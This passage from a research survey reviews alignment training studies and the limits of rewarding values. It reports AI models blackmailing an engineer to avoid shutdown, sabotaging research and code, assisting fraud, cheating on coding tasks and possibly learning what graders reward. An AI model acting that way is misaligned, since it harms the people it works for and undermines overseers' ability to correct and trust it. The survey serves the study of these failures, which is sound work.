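The harmful prompts lowered the trait-trained model's scores much less than the baseline's. The helpful prompt raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not simply stopped responding to such prompts.

In a second test, the team fine-tuned models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. Scores on HealthBench, which tests health answers, then fell by 0.31 for the trait-trained model and by 0.35 for a model without the trait training. The difference was much larger on general questions about alignment, where the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.07 and the other model's by 0.46.

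However, the comparison model in this second test had not gone through RL at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long RL run of any kind might make a model's existing conduct harder to change. Fine-tuning the standard-RL baseline on the same bad advice would separate the two explanations by showing whether ordinary technical RL protects a model's conduct. The team also warns that if RL does entrench behaviour in general, it could entrench bad behaviour too.

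### A replication with open models

OpenAI did not release its training conversations or environments, so Samyani and Jozdien made their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and published them in December 2026. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or about 51,000 responses in all. The ordinary part of the training mixture came from open tasks with checkable answers. The trained model showed more of the beneficial traits in subject areas left out of its training, did better on alignment benchmarks and resisted hostile character prompts better.

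The same method worked much less well on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest two main reasons: their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models anything, and newer models may have had less room to improve. The first would mean that the method needs better data as models improve, and the second that these models already behaved well on the tests. So far, the clear successes all involve OpenAI's models, so a developer with a different starting model can't count on the same gains.

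### Good actions compared with good reasons

Anthropic's work on the same problem began after its researchers tested models as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas in 2025 and found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. When the model acted as an agent, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

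The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The team generated scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only the responses in which the agent behaved well. They then improved the responses by giving the model that wrote them an extra instruction, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instruction before training. In the new responses, the agent took the same good actions but more often discussed the ethics behind them.

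In the third dataset, by contrast, the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant only talks. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average across three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
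| Cases like the test, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Cases like the test, good actions with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice about users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an agent declining to misbehave, in scenarios very similar to the test, hardly helped. Examples of the same kind were far more effective when they included reasons. Training on conversations in which the model advised users, and never had to act itself, matched the result of the largest set of test-like cases with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The reasons appeared in the visible response because the team turned off the model's private reasoning in all of these datasets.

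Training on advice about ethical dilemmas does little good unless the advice is sound. In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude compared each conversation with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and rewrote the response to fit. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

It is less clear why good actions alone taught the model so little. Related work at Google DeepMind suggests that example responses can teach a model a habit that none of them openly shows. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini that had learned to blackmail in a similar test. Having a different model write the responses to a small set of training prompts removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not. A filter that checks only the agent's actions in an example may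 therefore miss much of what a model learns from that example.

Training on cases that resemble a test also makes the test less informative. Such training lowered Claude's rate of blackmail but did not improve its results in a separate automated audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those cases.

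### Documents and stories about good conduct

A model can also learn about good conduct before it learns to answer questions. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat. The combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These models started from a different point than those in the table, so the 19% is not directly comparable with the 1% for advice.

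The most useful stories described a character's decisions and state of mind. About 12,000 of them (30 million tokens) showed AIs setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. None targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary conversations with users. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team suspects that the psychological content helped but can't rule out that any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well. Stories about kind AIs worked much less well in Tice's pretraining experiments, perhaps because they were less closely tied to a specific character and its reasons than Anthropic's were.

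Anthropic then tested whether the gains last through RL, using four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were also trained on the constitution documents, with different fine-tuning afterwards. After all four went through the same RL, those three kept their advantage on the dilemmas, on questions about the constitution and in a light version of the audit.

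That is encouraging, but this RL used environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it doesn't show that the gains would last through a month of RL on mathematics and code, or on tasks that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it. Anthropic's work on AI agents that develop alignment training methods also did not test whether the gains persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

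Variety within the safety training also helped. The team added descriptions of available tools and longer, more varied instructions to chat environments containing harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the task and the user's request stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the agent dilemmas. Apparently, even a superficial resemblance to agent work helps a model apply what it learned in chat to that work.

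### Identical examples, different values

Documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples. A *model spec* is a developer's description of how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models, trained them on synthetic documents about such a spec, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour.

In their clearest demonstration, the researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one spec, the preferences came from valuing affordability, and in the other, from valuing things associated with America. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in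 art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the same values less strongly.

The cheese conversations fit either value equally well, so fine-tuning strengthened the explanation that the documents had already made more available. A model might similarly write correct code because it wants to help or because it wants to score well, and training it on documents beforehand could in principle favour wanting to help.

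The team also tried the method on dilemmas similar to Anthropic's, in which an agent working with a company's email discovers that it may be replaced. The table shows how often two models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. But the spec in this experiment dealt directly with self-preservation and the fear of being shut down, which the test also measures, so the result is less surprising than the one with cheese. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B also reached almost zero without the documents. In that case, the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed, although a harder test might still show a difference between the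 two methods.

Li and colleagues used the same method to compare ways of writing a spec. They started with five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Sub-rules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. Knowing what a rule is for seems to make it harder to misapply, though this evidence comes from one kind of dilemma.

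### When later examples contradict the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later training is not neutral, a question the cheese experiment left open. It used an invented world where AI clerks assign trading crews to sea routes. Depending on the policy, a clerk either follows a charter that gives each route to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year or picks the cheapest crew.

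The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, which agrees with Li's result. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Replacing 2% of a profit-minded model's examples with ones that favoured the charter reduced its choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

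The 2% probably had so much influence because the other 98% fit both policies and so gave the model no reason to change. Only the 164 conflicting examples in fine-tuning distinguished between the two policies. A large amount of neutral technical training may similarly leave a model's values unchanged, while a small number of faulty tasks changes them. That makes the flawed tasks in Anthropic's production training more worrying, although RL may not respond to contrary evidence the way imitation does.

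The charter-trained model answered questions about the charter just as well after the 2% as before. It could state the rules, and its answers favoured following them over making a profit, but it usually chose the cheapest crew. A developer who tested it only by asking about its values would have missed the change.

The documents also gave only limited help with rules that the examples left out. When fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing a clerk applying them. When RL replaced fine-tuning on examples, the documents raised the rate at which another Gemma model followed the charter by only 8 points, compared with 34 points with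 examples. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then picked the cheapest crew. It may have forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

These experiments used an artificial task and mostly one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods than the published ones. But other evidence also suggests that the effect of training on documents can fade. Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training and that there was no clear benefit in more realistic chat and agent tests.

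### Broad gains and remaining failures

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is also cautious. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but the team investigates misbehaviour in Anthropic's models. Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, but later Claude models still broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

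Good results on the old dilemmas are also weak evidence of how a model will behave in new ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report four more kinds of failure in leading companies' models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

These reports are compatible with the broad gains at OpenAI. An average improvement of 9 points leaves many failures, and the health-trained model still scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests and found that a model's rank on one test only weakly predicted its rank on another, with an average correlation of 0.107. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation in scores, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. Good conduct therefore seems to have a general component that training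 can strengthen, but most of the variation between models depends on the test.

### Better values or better knowledge of the grader

Higher scores could also mean that a model has learned what graders reward. A reward-seeking model rewarded for candour about medical evidence might learn to expect rewards for candour in general. It would then become more honest about code too, and its scores would rise across many unrelated tests, as they did at OpenAI.

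Some evidence counts against this explanation. Sixteen of OpenAI's 53 evaluations used prompts from real use of its products, which are harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these 16. Its average gain on them was only 3.6 points, though, compared with 9.1 overall, so some of the improvement may depend on the model recognising a test. The gain could also be smaller because the baseline had less room to improve on ordinary prompts. A model may also think about graders even when nothing in the prompt suggests there is one.

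Training on documents is harder to explain this way, since no grader scores the model while it reads stories. But a model also learns what its developer wants from documents about a constitution, which is useful if it aims to please. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, so the knowledge did affect behaviour. They also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

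Researchers could test OpenAI's two models with the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They would give copies of each model opposite beliefs about whether graders or users value honesty. If trait training improved the model's values, the model should stay honest even when it believes its grader rewards something else.

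## Which human concerns the training leaves out

OpenAI had to choose its fifteen traits before it could reward them. A quality that nobody chooses and no program can check may get little attention in training, however much people care about it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, has argued for years that philosophy has this problem. The same reasoning applies to ethics, politics and caring for other people.

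### The argument and its premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning improves a model most where a grader can tell good responses from bad ones.
2. Graders can do this reliably in mathematics and code, but not in ethics, philosophy, politics or care.
3. Skill gained on checkable tasks carries over only partly to these other subjects.
4. Developers don't make up the difference in some other way.

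If all four are true, models will get better at building things faster than they get better at judging what is worth building.

The first premise is mostly right but less strict than it sounds. Training on chat against a reward model made Yin's small models much better at conversation, so a model can still learn a lot from an imperfect grader. In longer runs, though, a model starts to exploit the grader's faults.

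For the second premise, Dai's post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares doing philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators used to draw hands with six fingers or two thumbs. In both cases the training data contained few good examples. But anyone can spot a bad hand or photograph a good one, and image generators have since become much better at hands. Good philosophy, by contrast, is slow to produce, nobody has spelled out the principles behind it, and it is hard to tell whether a new answer is an improvement.

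Part of moral philosophy can be checked, however. The forum post *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* points out that some important results in ethics are already proofs that derive a controversial conclusion from axioms that seem reasonable. A program could check every step, but the proof shows only that one must either accept the conclusion or reject an axiom, not which of the two to do. The mathematics also tends to be easy. The hard part is finding the right setup, which no proof checker can do.

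The fourth premise is about money. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai suggests that developers may neglect philosophical ability because there is more market demand for technical ability, and so build AIs with a worse balance between the two than people have. The make-up of Beam's training data fits this prediction. Anthropic's work on its constitution is a partial exception, because the company puts effort into ethical reasoning that few customers ask for. Another commenter expected the gap between the two abilities to shrink, reasoning that humans are only just capable of philosophy and so AI has more room to improve on them there. The commenter called this intuition fragile and probably wrong.

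Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could become competent at philosophy by default. Humans were never selected for having true philosophical beliefs, yet they evolved a general ability to reason that they now use for philosophy. Training on checkable tasks might give AI a similar ability. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students. The essay also concedes that reasoning may only make beliefs consistent, so a model that starts from bad intuitions could end up with beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

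*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) might make models worse at philosophy. Philosophers often have to reject a question as it stands, but RLVR gives credit only for answering it, so a model might learn to treat contested questions as settled. The essay proposes testing this by giving two kinds of question to model checkpoints with different amounts of RLVR. Some would contain a false premise, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent (he did not). Others would present a contested matter as settled, such as which moral theory is correct. The author knows of no such comparison, so the idea has not yet been tested directly.

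### Judging research proposals

Of these concerns, research judgement has come closest to being tested. Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the need for philosophical competence in AI that assists with safety research. Such an AI would have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, often years before anyone could find out whether it was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models do this by asking them which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

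Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in answer to a motivating question. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with the members of the other pair only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After it, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly about. The team then kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 comparisons, and the team estimates that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

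The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, on about 55 of the 92. Coin flips would do at least that well in about 4% of attempts, and Fable 5 was the best of several models, so even this result might be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), and they did no better. Two scored near chance, and Astra scored below it. A year of very rapid progress in mathematics and programming had apparently not improved this skill, which is what the third premise predicts.

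The comparison favours the researchers, though, because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not, and because the test excludes the cases on which people were unsure. When researchers felt only weakly or moderately confident, they agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict, even after discussion. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have conferred. Fable 5 also improved when it had more computation for reasoning, but other models did not.

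Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how well each proposal answered it and too little on whether the research was worth doing. Training on problems where only answering the question matters could plausibly produce this habit, but nobody has traced it to training. Choosing between research proposals is also different from making ethical judgments, and even more different from comforting someone.

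### Whether better reasoning improves moral reasoning

Technical training seems likely to help with moral reasoning, because moral reasoning involves noticing what matters in a case, keeping track of several considerations and drawing a conclusion that follows from them. *MoReBench* (2025) grades this process instead of the verdict. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral cases and weighted each criterion by importance. The criteria include whether a response identifies the relevant considerations, explains how they bear on one another and helps the person see what their options would lead to.

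The study found that models favoured some moral theories over others, particularly a form of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. It also found that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, code and science predicted how well it did at moral reasoning. This is evidence against the hope that moral reasoning simply improves with technical skill. It is not evidence that technical training harms moral reasoning, since the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. The results on compassion after coding and helpfulness training also give no reason to think that code is especially damaging.

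Rubrics are also poor at rewarding moral progress. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had 13 models write their own rubrics for 500 dilemmas, with instructions to include at least 20 criteria that took no side between moral theories and reflected what most good responses would include. These conditions are sensible for a fair test, but an unusual argument earns little under them even if it is right. A panel of respected moralists in 1700 might well have written a rubric on the duties of plantation owners with no criterion about whether anyone should own the workers.

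In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do philosophy from being disposed to do it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to work out how people would extend their moral ideas to a new case. The harder problem is whether they would act on that knowledge, and benchmarks of moral reasoning mostly measure the ability.

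Carlsmith also doubts that all good reasoners would reach the same answers in ethics. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the use of pigs in medical experiments, yet people still care that the extension is recognisably theirs. If so, teaching a model ethics is more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics, and no amount of practice on checkable problems would be enough to teach it.

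How much this matters depends on the decision. A model doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and it can often ask when it is unsure. Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. Distinguishing it from persuasion takes judgement, and people will be exposed to capable models' arguments long before anyone has settled where the line is. Dai also worries about this, because a model that is better at persuasion than at philosophy could spread bad arguments that people can't resist.

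Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to work without an answer key. In the first, philosophers grade a generation of models on the quality of their reasoning, and the best of those models grade the next. This works only if a grader can recognise philosophy better than its own, and the *TASTE* results suggest that current models are weak judges even of ordinary research ideas. The second, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AIs that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. Developers would test them on checkable questions, such as forecasts, and put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. This depends on good methods carrying over from checkable questions to philosophical ones, which is the point in dispute.

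### When a reward for truth has a political lean

Rewarding a model for truth can still favour some political values over others. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used several popular datasets to train reward models to score true statements above false ones, then had them score political statements. The reward models tended to score left-leaning statements higher. Existing open reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, leaned the same way, and the larger ones leaned further.

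The political lean has several possible explanations. The datasets may contain some political content, or their true and false entries may happen to differ in style as left-leaning and right-leaning writing do. A reward model is also built from a pretrained language model, which may already associate the language of textbooks and fact-checkers with one side. On a subject such as climate change, one party's position may fit the scientific evidence better, in which case part of the lean would be accuracy. Accuracy can't explain a preference between two statements about what the government ought to do. Fulay and colleagues leave open what the models have learned about the relation between truth and politics.

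The finding applies to learned graders. A program that compares two numbers can't pass on a bias about taxation to the model it grades. But a developer who wants to reward truth in essays or news summaries needs a reward model or a judge model, and small preferences in such a grader can have large effects after enough RL.

Later work suggests that developers can reduce political bias if they try. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that makes the same request from two opposing political positions and compares how fully the model helps each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of the pairs of requests and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and had trained Claude for this quality, so the comparison favours its own model. The test also measures something different from Fulay's, since a model can help both sides equally well and still lean towards one when asked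 for its opinion.

### Similar answers to open questions

Training can also leave out part of the range of reasonable answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer and compared the responses of many models. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies often gave similar responses. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

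Preference training would produce some of this narrowing even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to an open question and 40% prefer answer B. The usual equation for reward models then puts A's score above B's by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

Suppose also that the model gave the two answers equally often before RL. Under the standard objective, with a drift penalty of size β, training that runs to completion makes the odds of A over B

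e^(0.405 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

If β is 1, the odds that the model gives the majority's answer are 1.5 to 1, which matches the split among people. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the answer that two fifths of people prefer appears less than 2% of the time, and if β is 0, meaning there is no penalty, that answer never appears.

RLVR can also narrow a model's output. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* summarises studies in which RLVR-trained models solve more problems than their base models when each has one attempt per problem, but fewer when each has many. Other groups dispute this and report that longer, better-regulated RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. The narrowing starts before RLVR. Researchers described it in RLHF models in 2022, and studies that track diversity throughout training find losses at every stage.

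Some of that loss is welcome, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops writing nonsense. Most measurements compare words and phrases, so it is hard to tell from them whether a model has fewer ideas or expresses the same ideas in fewer ways. Asking a model for several answers recovers some of the variety, which suggests that training has made the other answers rarer without removing them. But this does little for someone who asks a moral question once and reads one reply.

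### Proposals for choosing the values

One response is to ask the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI and voted on one another's proposals, and the team trained a Claude model on the resulting principles. These overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The model showed less social bias than the comparison model on nine dimensions, such as age and disability, and did as well in language and mathematics. This shows that a developer can train on public input with little loss of ability. But Anthropic and its partner decided whom to ask, which proposals to remove or merge, and how to turn votes into training data.

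*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman and colleagues, objects that the preferences such methods usually collect record what someone chose but not why, so they don't show whether a choice reflects a lasting value or a passing want. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning has expressed a preference for videos but may also value being rested for their children. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would represent values and social norms in a structured form that an AI could apply to new situations. It also argues that institutions, as well as AI systems, should answer to those values. It sketches uses in areas such as negotiation and regulation, but it is a research programme and doesn't measure how this training would change a large model. Someone would also have to decide which of a person's choices express their values, and leaving that decision to a developer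 would give it considerable power.

A third approach keeps the disagreement in the training data. Developers usually reduce it to a single score or, as *TASTE* does for good measurement reasons, discard the cases on which people differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. A bland answer that everyone finds acceptable can have the same average score as a bold one that half of people love and half hate, but the bold one has a wider range. The method detected conflicting aims in data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and taking the range into account made a model harder to trick into giving harmful answers. This is a useful safety gain, but it doesn't show that the model represents minority opinions more fairly.

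Jiang's team had 25 people rate each of a set of responses and found that reward models and judge models matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. *MoReBench* took a modest step towards accounting for such differences by drawing on at least two people's views for each rubric.

Carlsmith's question, "whose version of philosophy?", still applies, because a developer who trains a model on people's disagreements has to decide whose disagreement counts. Thoughtful people disagree about assisted dying, so a good answer would probably set out more than one view. But some people believe that vaccines cause autism, and a model that gave this answer as often as people believe it would mislead users.
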